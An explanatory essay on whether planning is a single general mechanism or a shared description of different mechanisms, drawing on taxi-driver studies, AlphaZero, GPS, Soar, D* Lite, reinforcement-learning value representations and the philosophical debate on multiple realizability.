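# Is general planning skill one mechanism or a shared description?

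## What is claimed when planning is called a general skill?

Planning is choosing actions by considering where they lead. Psychologists and neuroscientists study it in people and animals, and computer scientists build programs that do it. They all describe a planner in much the same words, as something that sets subgoals, notices obstacles and changes course when it has to. So people often speak of planning as a single general skill, which someone can have more or less of and can bring to any task. The shared description does not settle whether such a skill exists, because it could refer to one mechanism (a set of organised parts and operations inside a system) used in many tasks, or to quite different mechanisms whose effects are described in the same way.

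Whether general planning skill is one mechanism or a shared description matters in arguments about advanced AI, because some people expect a system that steers events well in a few domains to do so in others. That expectation would be reasonable if one planning mechanism served every domain, but it would have much less support if "planning" were a shared description of many separate mechanisms.

A delivery driver with a parcel for a house across the river heads for the bridge, finds it closed, and turns towards the next crossing downstream. A programmer who wants a chart of last year's sales first has to get the figures out of a spreadsheet, so he calls a function from a library, a package of ready-made code. The call fails because the installed version no longer contains that function. He reads the error message, saves the spreadsheet as plain text and loads that instead.

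The same three terms describe both cases. Subgoaling is reaching a goal through intermediate targets, such as the bridge for the driver and the loaded set of figures for the programmer. Obstacle detection is responding to the fact that the current course will not reach the goal, as the driver did at the closure and the programmer did when he found the function missing. Replanning is changing the course of action after an obstacle or a change in the task, which both of them then did. Each term is a functional label, meaning that it describes what a system does but leaves open how the system does it.

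Real drivers describe their planning in ways that match the example. In *The dynamic nature of cognition during wayfinding*, Spiers and Maguire (2008) had twenty licensed London taxi drivers carry imaginary customers through a detailed video-game copy of central London. The drivers then watched a recording of their journeys and described what they had been thinking from moment to moment. Sometimes they had planned only as far as an intermediate point and filled in the rest once they got there. They often replanned because a street was blocked, which several of them said was common in London.

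### Marr's three levels

The usual way to separate what a system does from how it does it comes from the vision scientist David Marr. His book *Vision* (1982) explains the idea with a supermarket cash register.

At the computational level, the question is what the device does and why. The register adds: it takes pairs of numbers to single numbers, so that 3 and 4 give 7, and this holds whether someone writes the numbers in Arabic, Roman or binary notation. The "why" concerns the fit between addition and shopping. A customer who buys nothing should pay nothing, and adding nothing to a purchase should leave its price alone. The order in which the goods reach the cashier should make no difference to the total, and neither should splitting them into two piles and paying for each. Buying an item and returning it should cost nothing overall. Marr points out that these conditions define addition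 mathematically, which is why a register that multiplied prices would be the wrong machine for the job. (One free item would bring the whole bill to zero.)

The algorithmic level covers how the numbers are represented and the procedure for adding them. A typical register uses Arabic numerals, adds the rightmost digits first and carries when a sum exceeds 9, but other representations and procedures would give the same totals. The implementational level is the physical one. Marr compares the register's wires and transistors with a child who adds on paper from right to left. The two may follow the same algorithm in entirely different materials. According to Marr, the three levels constrain one another only loosely, so a decision at one leaves a wide choice at the other two.

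A functional label such as "subgoaling" belongs to the computational level, but it describes only what is done. A theory at that level also has to explain why subgoals suit the task. In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022) propose that people break tasks up to reduce the computation planning requires while still performing well. Suppose that the driver's route has ten junctions with three ways out of each. There are then 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences of turns to compare. If she fixes the bridge as a halfway target, she compares 3⁵ = 243 ways of reaching it and another 243 ways onward, 486 in all. This helps only if good routes cross the bridge. In an experiment with 806 participants and 30 different networks of connected points, Correa and colleagues found that people's responses agreed better with their account than with two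 rival accounts of how one ought to divide a task. The responses agreed best with a rule of thumb that the account justifies, which favours points, such as bridges, that lie on many of the shortest paths between other points.

This reasoning applies to any system for which planning takes time or effort, including the programmer. Two systems may therefore both come to use subgoals because it helps with their tasks, without sharing a mechanism. Philosophers use the term "multiple realizability" for the possibility that different mechanisms carry out the same function, and they disagree about its consequences.

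Even people who do the same job in the same city plan differently at the algorithmic level. The taxi drivers usually chose their streets starting from where they were, but occasionally one worked backwards from the destination. Some planned several routes in advance in case of trouble. "Route planning" correctly describes all of this but leaves out the differences in procedure.

### Two readings of each label

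The three labels are also ambiguous because each can be used to describe an observable pattern in behaviour or to make a claim about the process behind it.

On the observable reading, a system has a subgoal if it passes through an intermediate state on its way to the goal. On the process reading, it has a subgoal if it represents that state internally and the representation controls what it does. A driver who follows a satnav turn by turn may cross a bridge every morning without ever thinking of it. The bridge is then a subgoal only on the observable reading.

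Obstacle detection divides in the same way. A simple robot vacuum cleaner reverses whenever something presses its bumper. An observer can call this responding to an obstacle, although nothing in the machine represents a route or the fact that the route will fail. The observable pattern in replanning is a switch to a new course that still reaches the goal. On the process reading, the system also worked out the new course from the changed situation. A driver whose instructions include "if the bridge is shut, take the ferry" shows the pattern, but someone else worked out the alternative route.

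Behaviour often doesn't show which of these readings is right. In Spiers and Maguire's example, a driver who stops at a junction may be getting her bearings, looking ahead or making a decision. The stop looks the same to an onlooker in each case, so the researchers collected verbal reports. These are limited too, because people can only report processes that they are aware of and can put into words.

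Neuroscientists have looked for more direct evidence that people represent subgoals. Ribas-Fernandes, Solway and colleagues (2011), in *A Neural Signature of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, used a delivery task. In one version, participants earn ten cents for steering a truck on a screen to an envelope and then on to a house. In two thirds of the trials, the envelope jumps to a new place before the truck reaches it. If a jump brings the envelope nearer but leaves the length of the whole trip unchanged, the brain would have something new to register only if it tracked the subgoal as well as the final reward. *Surprise-minimization as a solution to the structural credit assignment problem* summarizes this line of research as showing that the brain has signals for achieving subgoals that are separate from its signals for unexpected reward. That favours the process reading for people in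 such tasks, but the subgoal signals could still be a by-product, and the process reading requires that the subgoal representation guide how people steer.

AI researchers have applied both readings to the same kind of program. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) studied neural networks that learned by trial and error to solve puzzles, including Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Many definitions of planning require look-ahead search, which means choosing an action by computing the consequences of several possible sequences of actions. Guez and colleagues set that requirement aside and took what they call a "behaviourist approach". They tested whether the program could handle new layouts, learn from relatively little data, and improve its results when given extra computing time.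 It did well on all three.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, considered such results only a partial answer, because mechanisms other than planning might produce the same behaviour. By their definition, an agent plans only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and chooses actions influenced by them. To test for this, they read out the internal states of a Sokoban program of this type, altered them to see whether its behaviour changed, and concluded that the program does plan. The two groups agree about this program, but a different one could pass the behavioural tests and fail the internal ones.

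### Four claims and what they predict

"Planning is a general skill" can mean at least four things, which the table lists from weakest to strongest. They differ in what they predict about transfer, meaning better performance on one task because of learning or ability acquired on another.

| Claim | What it asserts about two tasks | What it predicts about transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Same description | The labels fit what the system does in both tasks. | Nothing by itself. |
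| Same procedure, separate copies | The same kind of algorithm solves both tasks, but each task has its own learned or built instance. | Practice on one task leaves the other unchanged. The two performances may still have similar strengths and weaknesses. |
| Shared component | One and the same part of the system does work in both tasks. | Practice that improves this part helps in both tasks, and damage to it harms both. A new domain still takes learning. |
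| Shared component, no new domain knowledge | The shared part also works in a domain about which the system has learned nothing beyond the rules and the goal. | Good performance from the first attempts in the new domain. |

The weakest claim is true of both the driver and the programmer, but it gives no reason to think the driver would be any good at programming. To make a prediction from it, one must argue separately that the label is projectible, meaning that what holds in some of the cases it covers can reasonably be expected in the others.

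AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, is an unusually clear example of the same procedure in separate copies. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe its two parts. One is a neural network that takes in a board position *s* and gives two outputs:

(**p**, *v*) = *f*θ(*s*)

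Here **p** is a list of probabilities for the possible moves, *v* is an estimate of how the game will end, and θ is the network's adjustable parameters. The other part is a look-ahead search that simulates many continuations from the current position. It favours moves that it has seldom tried, that the network assigns a high probability, and that lead to positions with high estimated value. From these simulations it produces a new and usually better list of move probabilities, **π**.

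AlphaZero learns by playing against itself. After each game, training adjusts θ to reduce the quantity

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

where *z* is the result of the game: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those that the search found, and the third keeps the parameters from growing too large. Whatever the program learns about a game beyond its rules is therefore stored in θ.

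Silver and colleagues used this procedure for chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go, with the same network design and almost the same settings, but they trained a separate instance for each game from random parameters. The chess instance overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. The shogi instance overtook Elmo, a champion shogi program, in less than two hours, and the Go instance took eight hours to overtake an earlier DeepMind program that had beaten a top professional. In 100-game matches, AlphaZero lost no games to Stockfish and eight to Elmo.

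These successes do not amount to a skill that transfers between games. Plaat (2026) explains in *Learning to Play* that a network trained on shogi or chess cannot play Go well, and that even the input and output layers differ from game to game. The word "general" in the title of the AlphaZero paper describes the learning method. That generality supports the forecast that the method could master a similar board game, given time to train, but not that a strong chess instance will play that game well without further training.

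The common procedure is visible in how the instances play. In both chess and shogi, AlphaZero examined far fewer positions per second than its opponent (80 thousand against 70 million in chess, 40 thousand against 35 million in shogi) and gained more from extra thinking time. Marr points out that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits. Similar patterns of gain and failure on two tasks are therefore some evidence for a similar procedure, but they cannot show whether the system has one copy of it or two.

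AlphaZero's engineers decided what to keep separate, so we know this from its design. In a brain or a trained network, researchers have to find out what is separate. In a network, they look for a circuit, which is a set of internal parts that they have shown to cause a particular behaviour, and then check whether the same circuit is at work in a second task.

Engineers could make AlphaZero's search a shared component with a small change, by connecting a single running search to all three trained networks and switching between them according to the game. A repair that made this search faster would then probably improve play in chess, shogi and Go together. Practice or repair transfers in this way only if it improves the shared part itself and that part is what limits performance in the other task. A driver who gets better at rerouting may have become better at keeping several alternatives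 in mind, which could conceivably help her with a failing program. But she may only have learned where the other bridges are, which would not help with the program.

The modified AlphaZero would still play a fourth game badly. Its search would work as before, but no network would have learned which positions in that game are promising. The strongest claim therefore requires more than a shared component. The component must also perform well in a new domain without first learning anything about it beyond which actions are available and what counts as success, which every planner has to know. This claim is false for AlphaZero's search. The rules of each game supplied that basic information, but with an untrained network AlphaZero began from random play, and DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the practice games that made it strong.

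This is harder to test in people. If the driver handled her first failed library call well, the reason might be a planning ability that works anywhere, or something she already knew about computers. Only a domain that is really new to her could separate the two explanations, and her first attempts there would be better evidence than her results after a week of practice.

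## How do different mechanisms produce the same subgoals, obstacle responses and replanning?

AlphaZero's chess, shogi and Go instances run the same procedure with different learned parameters. Other systems also fit the labels "subgoaling", "obstacle detection" and "replanning", but their procedures have much less in common. Five mechanisms from AI research and the study of learning illustrate these differences.

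### Means-ends analysis

*Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958) describes the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program written by Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon. GPS uses means-ends analysis. It compares the current situation with the goal, picks a difference between them, and looks for an operator (a permitted action) that reduces differences of that kind.

Suppose the delivery driver worked this way. Her parcel is at the depot and should be at the customer's house, and driving reduces differences in location. But driving requires fuel and her tank is empty, so filling it becomes a subgoal, even though this doesn't bring the parcel any closer to the house.

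GPS reaches such subgoals through three kinds of goal. A goal of transforming one thing into another leads to a goal of reducing the difference between them, which leads to a goal of applying an operator. If the operator's conditions do not yet hold, GPS sets a goal of making them hold and repeats the process for that goal.

An online summary, *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*, reprints part of a record of GPS turning one logical formula into another, "(Q or P) and R". At one point GPS has to change the left half of the formula it has reached. It tries rule R5, but the left half does not have the form R5 requires. Giving it that form would mean reducing another difference, and GPS rejects this goal as "No easier than Goal 6", an earlier goal. It then tries R6, which produces "(P or Q) and R". Finally, R1 swaps P and Q, which completes the proof.

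An observer could fairly say that GPS met an obstacle and replanned, although nothing outside the program had changed. The obstacle was a rule that did not fit and a subgoal that was not expected to lead to progress. The new plan was to try the next rule that might reduce the same difference.

Lecture notes from UT Austin describe GPS as an attempt at a general mechanism that could solve problems in a new area, given knowledge about that area. Someone has to specify the objects and operators, which differences to look for, and which operators reduce them. In the driver's case, they would have to specify that driving changes a parcel's location and that refuelling fills a tank.

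### Soar: one component behind every impasse

Means-ends analysis works badly when reaching one subgoal means undoing another, as in the Eight Puzzle. Eight numbered tiles sit in a three-by-three frame with one empty cell, and the player slides neighbouring tiles into the empty cell until all the tiles are in order. With tiles 1 and 2 in place, the player may have to move tile 2 away to get tile 3 in.

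*Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985) used this puzzle to demonstrate Soar, a cognitive architecture, which is a fixed set of memories and procedures on which programmers build systems for particular tasks. According to *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022), every Soar system runs on the same architecture. Programmers build each system by adding knowledge, much of it as if-then rules, and never edit the underlying code.

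Some rules propose operators and others state preferences among them, for instance that one move is better than another. When no more rules apply, a fixed decision procedure reads the preferences and selects an operator. If the preferences do not settle the choice, Soar has reached an impasse. The 1985 version distinguishes four kinds:

- a no-change impasse, in which no rule suggests what to do next;
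- a tie, in which several candidates remain and nothing ranks them;
- a conflict, in which each of two candidates counts as better than the other;
- a rejection, in which the rules have ruled out every candidate.

Soar responds to every impasse by creating a subgoal to resolve it. The same decision procedure runs inside the subgoal, so an impasse there creates another subgoal. Laird and colleagues call this "universal subgoaling".

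In the worked example, the empty cell starts at the left of the middle row and must first move to the centre. Soar selects an operator called place-blank, but no rule carries it out directly, so Soar creates a subgoal to do so. Three tiles could slide into the empty cell, and no rule ranks one above the others, so Soar creates a second subgoal to break the tie. It starts by evaluating the move that slides tile 8 to the left. It has no rule for that evaluation either, so it creates a third subgoal, in which it tries the move on an internal copy of the board. The move puts the empty cell in the centre, so Soar prefers it, selects it and discards the two lower subgoals.

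If the move had failed, another tie would have come up one step deeper, and then perhaps another. This repeated process is a look-ahead search. It comes from the general response to impasses, so the programmers did not have to write a separate search routine for the puzzle.

In Soar, the labels refer to a shared component. The same decision procedure detects impasses and the same mechanism creates subgoals in every task. Laird and colleagues list tasks as different as the Tower of Hanoi, syllogisms and configuring computers. A fault in how Soar handles ties, for example, should therefore cause trouble in any task where ties arise.

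The component still needs domain knowledge. For the Eight Puzzle, programmers had to write rules that propose the right problem space (the possible board positions and the moves between them), create the starting position, carry out the moves and recognise the goal. For a task with toy blocks, Soar Group's *The Soar Architecture* similarly specifies three blocks on a table, operators that move one block at a time, and the tower to build.

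Soar can start on a new puzzle by searching exhaustively, given little more than the rules and the goal, which is all that the strongest claim about general planning skill allows. But it was too slow to find some of the longer solutions to the Eight Puzzle, which required searches at least eight moves deep. For those, a person pointed Soar to the right move at each tie, and Soar then checked that the move worked. The strongest claim therefore holds for the 1985 version of Soar only where the domain is small enough to search.

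The word "subgoal" also refers to two different things in this example. Soar itself created subgoals such as breaking a tie. Its programmers supplied the intermediate targets for the puzzle, which were to place the gap, then the gap and tile 1, then those and tile 2, and so on. This order lets Soar move a tile that is already in place, as long as it puts the tile back before the current step ends. In a new domain, Soar could deal with impasses in the same way, but someone would have to find equally good targets or leave Soar to search without them. Laird now prefers to call what an impasse creates a "substate", because any subgoal is only part of the information it contains.

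An obstacle does not always produce an impasse. Laird describes a robot with a rule that proposes moving forward when the path is clear. When something blocks the path, the rule no longer applies and the proposal disappears. If the rules still favour another action, the robot takes it. An impasse can also arise when nothing has gone wrong, because an action takes time to finish, and the robot then usually waits.

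Soar learns from its subgoals by chunking. When work in a subgoal produces a result, Soar forms a new rule from that result and the facts it examined. In a similar situation later, the rule supplies the result at once and the impasse does not occur. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) still describes a Soar impasse as opening a separate decision process whose result can become a rule.

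These rules transfer within the puzzle. Laird and colleagues calculated that a full set of solutions would take 230 rules if each rule served only one step of one solution, or 170 if Soar was also told not to reverse its last move. With transfer, Soar needed only 61, because many solutions end in the same moves, others are rotations or reflections of one another, and some patterns for placing one tile also work for a different tile.

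Much of this transfer depended on how the programmers had described the board. If they had instead listed the tiles with their positions, Soar could have looked up a position only by first looking up which tile was there. Its new rules would have mentioned particular tiles and failed to apply to others. Learned rules also keep fixed terms such as "eight-puzzle", and a rule containing that term cannot apply in the Tower of Hanoi. Soar uses the same subgoaling component in both puzzles, but what it learns in one may not help in the other.

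Chunking also changes how Soar performs the same task. Soar may find a move by look-ahead search on its first attempt, and a stored rule may select the same move directly on the next. The description "it chose a good route to the goal" would be true of both attempts.

### Repairing a route

Koenig and Likhachev's *D\* Lite* (2002) describes a way for a robot to reach a known destination across unknown ground. The robot divides the ground into a grid and sees only the eight cells around it. It assumes it can cross any cell it has not seen, computes a shortest route, and follows it until it finds a blocked cell.

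The algorithm, D* Lite, stores an estimate *g*(*s*) of the distance from each cell *s* to the destination. It checks this against a second estimate, which it computes from the neighbouring cells:

rhs(*s*) = min over neighbours *s*′ of [*c*(*s*, *s*′) + *g*(*s*′)]

Here *c*(*s*, *s*′) is the cost of the step from *s* to *s*′, and rhs is 0 at the destination. A step normally costs 1, but its cost becomes infinite when the robot discovers that it is impossible. If the two estimates for a cell then differ, D* Lite puts the cell on a list for repair. It works through the list, favouring cells likely to lie on a good route from the robot's current position, and stops when it has a shortest route.

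In the example of the driver and the closed bridge, suppose her usual route runs from junction S to A, over the bridge to B, and on to the customer at G. A detour runs from S through C, D and E to G, and every link is one kilometre long. The stored distances to G, in kilometres, are 3 from S, 2 from A and 1 from B on the usual route, and 3 from C, 2 from D and 1 from E on the detour.

At A she finds the bridge closed, so the cost of going from A to B becomes infinite. The only other way out of A is back to S, but the distance stored for S also assumed the bridge was open. D* Lite corrects the distance for S to 1 + 3 = 4, through C, and the distance for A to 1 + 4 = 5, through S. The distances stored for B, C, D and E remain correct. She can now follow the decreasing distances from A through S, C, D and E to the customer.

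In D* Lite, an obstacle is a step whose cost has risen, and replanning means updating the distances this affects. The robot always moves to the neighbour with the lowest total of step cost and remaining distance, and the algorithm does not mark any cell as a subgoal. The driver passes through C on her way to G, so C is a subgoal on the observable reading, but D* Lite stores the same kind of number for C as for every other junction.

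Koenig and Likhachev designed D* Lite to behave the same way as an older program, Focussed D*, but with a different algorithm. A robot that planned its route from scratch after every discovery could also follow the same path. The methods they tested all moved the robot in the same way, so they compared only how much computation each needed. In simulated terrain, D* Lite needed less than both a version that searched from scratch each time and one without estimates to guide the search, in one comparison by more than a factor of seven. Outside simulation, IDM Lab's project page, *Fast Replanning*, reports that a Mars rover and the winning car in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles, used variants or ideas from this line of work.

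D* Lite can handle any change in the weight assigned to a step, including a road that reopens. If the destination changed, it would have to start again, because every distance it stores is a distance to the old destination.

### Stored values and stored expectations

GPS, Soar's look-ahead and D* Lite all use some description of what actions do. An agent can also choose well without one, by remembering how much reward its choices have led to. In reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from reward, this memory often takes the form of cached action values. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) gives the standard definition:

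*Q*(*s*, *a*) = E[*R*(*s*₀) + γ*R*(*s*₁) + γ²*R*(*s*₂) + …]

This is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then behaves as usual. E is the expected value, *R*(*s*₀) is the reward in the starting state, *R*(*s*₁) is the reward in the next state, and so on. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, unless it equals 1. The agent usually takes the available action with the highest stored number.

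A driver who worked this way would have one number for turning left out of the depot and another for turning right. She turns left and crosses the bridge because left turns have paid well. After the bridge closes, her trips by that route go badly. The value of the last turn before the bridge falls first, and those of earlier turns follow as she repeats the trip. Eventually she turns right at the depot. An onlooker might say that she noticed an obstacle and replanned, but she has never represented the bridge as a step towards the customer, or its closure as the reason for her change. (Even a controller that only follows a gradient, such as rising warmth, can sometimes get round an obstacle.)

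The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced, falls between cached values and look-ahead search. It keeps two kinds of information apart and combines them when the agent needs to value a state:

*V*(*s*) = Σ *M*(*s*, *s*′) *R*(*s*′), summed over all states *s*′

*M*(*s*, *s*′) is the number of visits the agent expects to make to state *s*′ if it starts in *s* and behaves as usual, with later visits discounted if γ is below 1. *R*(*s*′) is the reward it currently expects there. A driver with this representation knows that a left turn at the depot usually takes her to the customers across the river. If those customers start paying less, she can multiply her stored expectations by the new payments and immediately turn right instead.

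*Reward Bases* (2024) points out that such an agent can recompute all its values at once when given a new set of rewards. Its stored expectations change more slowly, because each move from one state to the next updates only the row of *M* for the state it has just left. According to *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (2017), choices that seem to require look-ahead may therefore come from a process much closer to the one behind cached values.

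The successor representation has no separate term for subgoals or obstacles either. Even if an agent expects to visit a bridge on most trips, the bridge enters the formula like any other state.

### Two changes, three responses

A problem with six states shows how these differences affect choices. State 1 leads to state 3 and then to state 5, while state 2 leads to state 4 and then to state 6. State 5 gives a reward of 10, state 6 gives a reward of 1, and the others give none. There is no discounting, and the agent chooses only whether to start in state 1 or state 2.

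After enough experience, look-ahead search, the successor representation and cached values all favour state 1. An agent with look-ahead search follows the links and finds that 1 leads to 10 and 2 leads to 1. An agent with cached values has stored 10 for choosing state 1 and 1 for choosing state 2. The agent with the successor representation has stored these expected visits, which include the state it starts from:

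| Starting state | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only states 5 and 6 pay anything, so the values of the two starting states are:

*V*(1) = 1 × 10 + 0 × 1 = 10

*V*(2) = 0 × 10 + 1 × 1 = 1

Now swap the rewards, so that 5 pays 1 and 6 pays 10. The agent gets experience of the change only from states 3 and 4 onward, because someone places it directly in those states. It has no chance to travel from 1 or 2. (*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (2024) describes an experiment on people with this design.)

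The look-ahead agent learns the new rewards, follows the links from 1 and 2, and switches to state 2. The agent with the successor representation also switches. Its expected visits are still correct, and with the new rewards they give *V*(1) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 10 = 1 and *V*(2) = 0 × 1 + 1 × 10 = 10. The agent with cached values learns that state 3 is now worth 1 and state 4 is worth 10, but it has not repeated the choice between 1 and 2, so its stored values for that choice are still 10 and 1. It goes to state 1 and earns 1.

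The second test restores the original rewards and swaps the links instead, so that state 3 leads to 6 and state 4 leads to 5. The agent again gets new experience only from 3 and 4 onward. The look-ahead agent replaces these two links in its description of the problem. It then finds that 1 leads through 3 to a reward of 1 and 2 leads through 4 to a reward of 10, so it switches to state 2.

This time the successor representation fails. The agent corrects the row for state 3, which now contains a visit to 6, and the row for state 4, which now contains a visit to 5. The rows for states 1 and 2 have not changed, so they still give *V*(1) = 10 and *V*(2) = 1. The agent values state 3 correctly at 1 but state 1 at 10, even though state 1 leads only to state 3. It chooses state 1, just as the agent with cached values does.

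| Mechanism | Before any change | Rewards swapped | Links swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead search | 1 worth 10, 2 worth 1: chooses 1 | 1 worth 1, 2 worth 10: chooses 2 | 1 worth 1, 2 worth 10: chooses 2 |
| Successor representation | 1 worth 10, 2 worth 1: chooses 1 | 1 worth 1, 2 worth 10: chooses 2 | 1 worth 10, 2 worth 1: chooses 1 |
| Cached action values | 1 worth 10, 2 worth 1: chooses 1 | 1 worth 10, 2 worth 1: chooses 1 | 1 worth 10, 2 worth 1: chooses 1 |

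The mistakes need not last. Suppose one trip is enough to replace an old estimate with a new one. An agent that wrongly chose state 1 then lowers its estimate for that state to 1, which leaves the two choices tied. Once it tries state 2, it finds the 10 and chooses correctly from then on. Someone who checked only after several trips would conclude that all three agents had replanned.

Saying that a system replans therefore doesn't tell us which changes it can cope with, or how much new experience it needs first. A test that changes only the rewards cannot distinguish look-ahead search from the successor representation, so passing it is a poor reason to expect a system to cope when a road closes. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* (2021) also notes that the successor representation has difficulty when links change, and researchers have found the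 same difficulty in people.

A single system may also replan in more than one way. Laird explains that Soar can store action values in some of its rules and use them when its other preferences do not settle a choice. It may therefore respond to one change by searching in a substate and to another by gradually adjusting stored values. Predicting its response to a particular change requires knowing which process will make the choice.

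| Mechanism | What counts as a subgoal | What counts as an obstacle | What counts as a replan | Where it runs into trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means-ends analysis in GPS | A difference to reduce, or a condition that an operator requires | An operator that does not fit, or a subgoal that is no easier than an earlier one | Trying another operator for the same difference | Tasks in which reaching one subgoal undoes another |
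| Soar | Resolving an impasse | Preferences that do not settle the next choice | A choice that follows from work on the impasse | Large domains in which it has little knowledge beyond the rules and the goal |
| D* Lite | No special target, though an observer may pick out any cell on the route | A step whose cost has risen | Repairing the stored distances that affect the route | A new destination |
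| Successor representation | No special target, though the agent may expect to visit some states often | Nothing separate from changes in reward or expected visits | Combining expected visits with new rewards, or learning new expected visits | Changed links, until the agent has travelled from the earlier states again |
| Cached action values | No special target | Nothing separate from a fall in stored value | Choosing another action once its value is higher | Changed rewards or links further on, until the agent has tried the earlier choices again |

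## If one label covers several mechanisms, can it still support predictions?

Suppose an engineer tests a hundred route planners and finds that all of them cope when the roads near the destination change. Someone then gives her another device and tells her only that it plans routes. If the first hundred all used look-ahead search and the new one relies on a successor representation, it will choose badly until it has made the earlier part of the trip again. Her tests were sound, but she generalized to all route planners a result she had shown only for look-ahead search.

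She assumed that "route planner" is projectible, meaning that a finding about some route planners gives at least a weak reason to expect the same of the next. As Kim (1992) explains in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, seeing green emeralds gives us reason to expect that the next emerald will be green. By contrast, a man can show that all the coins in his pocket are copper by taking out every one, but finding that the first few are copper gives him little reason to expect the same of the last.

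### Why functional labels might support laws

Philosophers first debated this question about pain. In *Psychological Predicates* (1967), Hilary Putnam considered the view that pain is a particular physical and chemical state of the brain. That view requires a state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses are all in whenever they feel pain, and that no creature could be in without feeling pain. Putnam thought there was no such state, and proposed that what pains share is their function. *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (2024) points out that much of the later agreement with Putnam rested on thought experiments about aliens and intelligent machines. We don't need thought experiments for planning, because programs as different as GPS and D* Lite already do it.

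In *Special Sciences*, Fodor (1974) extended the argument beyond pain to every science other than physics. His main example is Gresham's law in economics. When two kinds of money have the same face value but one is worth more in itself, people hoard the more valuable kind and spend the other. Money can consist of strings of beads, dollar bills or signatures on cheques, so a physical description of every possible payment would be what Fodor calls "wildly disjunctive", a long list of unrelated items joined by "or". Economists can still state the law and test it. If they treated each physical form as a separate kind of money, they could not state a general law.

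Fodor also explains how one law can hold across many mechanisms. Take the generalization that a system which finds its usual road closed switches to a detour that works. Write *S*₁ for finding the road closed and *S*₂ for taking the detour:

*S*₁ → *S*₂

Each type of planner has its own version of the two events, so the single generalization depends on several connections at a lower level:

*P*₁ → *P*₁\* (D* Lite: a cost rises, and the corrected distances lead round the closure)

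*P*₂ → *P*₂\* (cached values: a stored value falls, and a different action comes out on top)

The generalization has an exception whenever a system realizes *S*₁ in a way that leads to none of the versions of *S*₂. For example, if someone drives the agent with cached values straight to the closed bridge, its value for the first turn out of the depot does not change, so it heads for the bridge again on its next trip. Fodor expects laws outside physics to have exceptions like this, and expects scientists to explain them at the lower level. But someone who knows only that the agent replans cannot predict when such exceptions will occur.

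### Jade

Kim accepts that psychological states have different physical realizations in different creatures, but he thinks Putnam and Fodor drew the wrong conclusion from it. His example is jade. People once took jade to be a single mineral, but it turned out to be two, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. Now consider the generalization that jade is green. Suppose millions of samples have been green, and then someone checks the records and finds that every sample was jadeite. The records support "jadeite is green" very well. According to Kim, they give no support to "nephrite is green", so we should no longer think of "jade is green" as well confirmed, even though every sample was jade and every sample was green. (Jade can also be white, but nothing in the argument depends on the colour.)

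Kim adds that if such evidence did count, claims would be far too easy to confirm. Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, illustrates this with a medical case. Suppose doctors have 50,000 records of people with arthritis whom ibuprofen helped, and no records of failure. Each of these patients also fits the description "has arthritis or lupus". If that description were projectible, the records would support the claim that ibuprofen helps everyone with arthritis or lupus, and so the claim that it helps people with lupus, even though the records contain no information about lupus.

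A description with an "or" in it is a poor basis for prediction when the items it lists differ in ways that matter to the prediction. "African emerald or non-African emerald" doesn't have this problem, because both items are emeralds, and an emerald from one continent is good evidence about those from another.

Kim thinks pain is in the same position as jade. Suppose psychologists establish that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious. This happens because of how human brains work, so if Martian brains work quite differently, the human results give us no reason to expect Martians to become anxious too. Psychology then splits into human psychology, Martian psychology and so on. Kim doesn't deny that pain exists, or that jade does. He also allows people to assemble a general psychology from the separate ones, as long as they are "careful, above all, with [their] inductions".

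### The argument applied to planners

With "planner" in place of "jade", Kim's reasoning has four premises:

1. Planners have different mechanisms.
2. Whatever a planner regularly does, it does because of the mechanism inside it.
3. The mechanisms are so unlike that a finding about one gives no reason to expect the same of another.
4. "Planner" covers exactly the same systems as a list of mechanisms ("look-ahead search, or successor representation, or cached values, or …"), so it is no more projectible than the list.

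It would follow that a finding about some planners tells us nothing about a planner with a different mechanism.

#### How different do two mechanisms have to be?

Two robots can follow the same path even if one repairs its route with D* Lite and the other searches from scratch each time. We can treat them as one kind of planner if we only want to predict where they will go, but we have to distinguish them to predict how much computing power they need. So whether we say planners have different mechanisms depends on how finely we describe them.

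William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argue in *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1999) that philosophers often carelessly describe a function coarsely and its mechanisms finely, so it is no surprise that one function seems to have many mechanisms. The delivery driver and the programmer in the earlier example both "replan", which is a very coarse description. Comparing their brains cell by cell would certainly reveal differences. But an equally fine description of what they do would give us two functions, because one finds a way round a closed bridge and the other converts a spreadsheet to plain text. Bechtel and Mundale add that neuroscientists map the human brain partly by comparing it with the brains of other species, which would be a strange method if each species used different mechanisms for the same functions.

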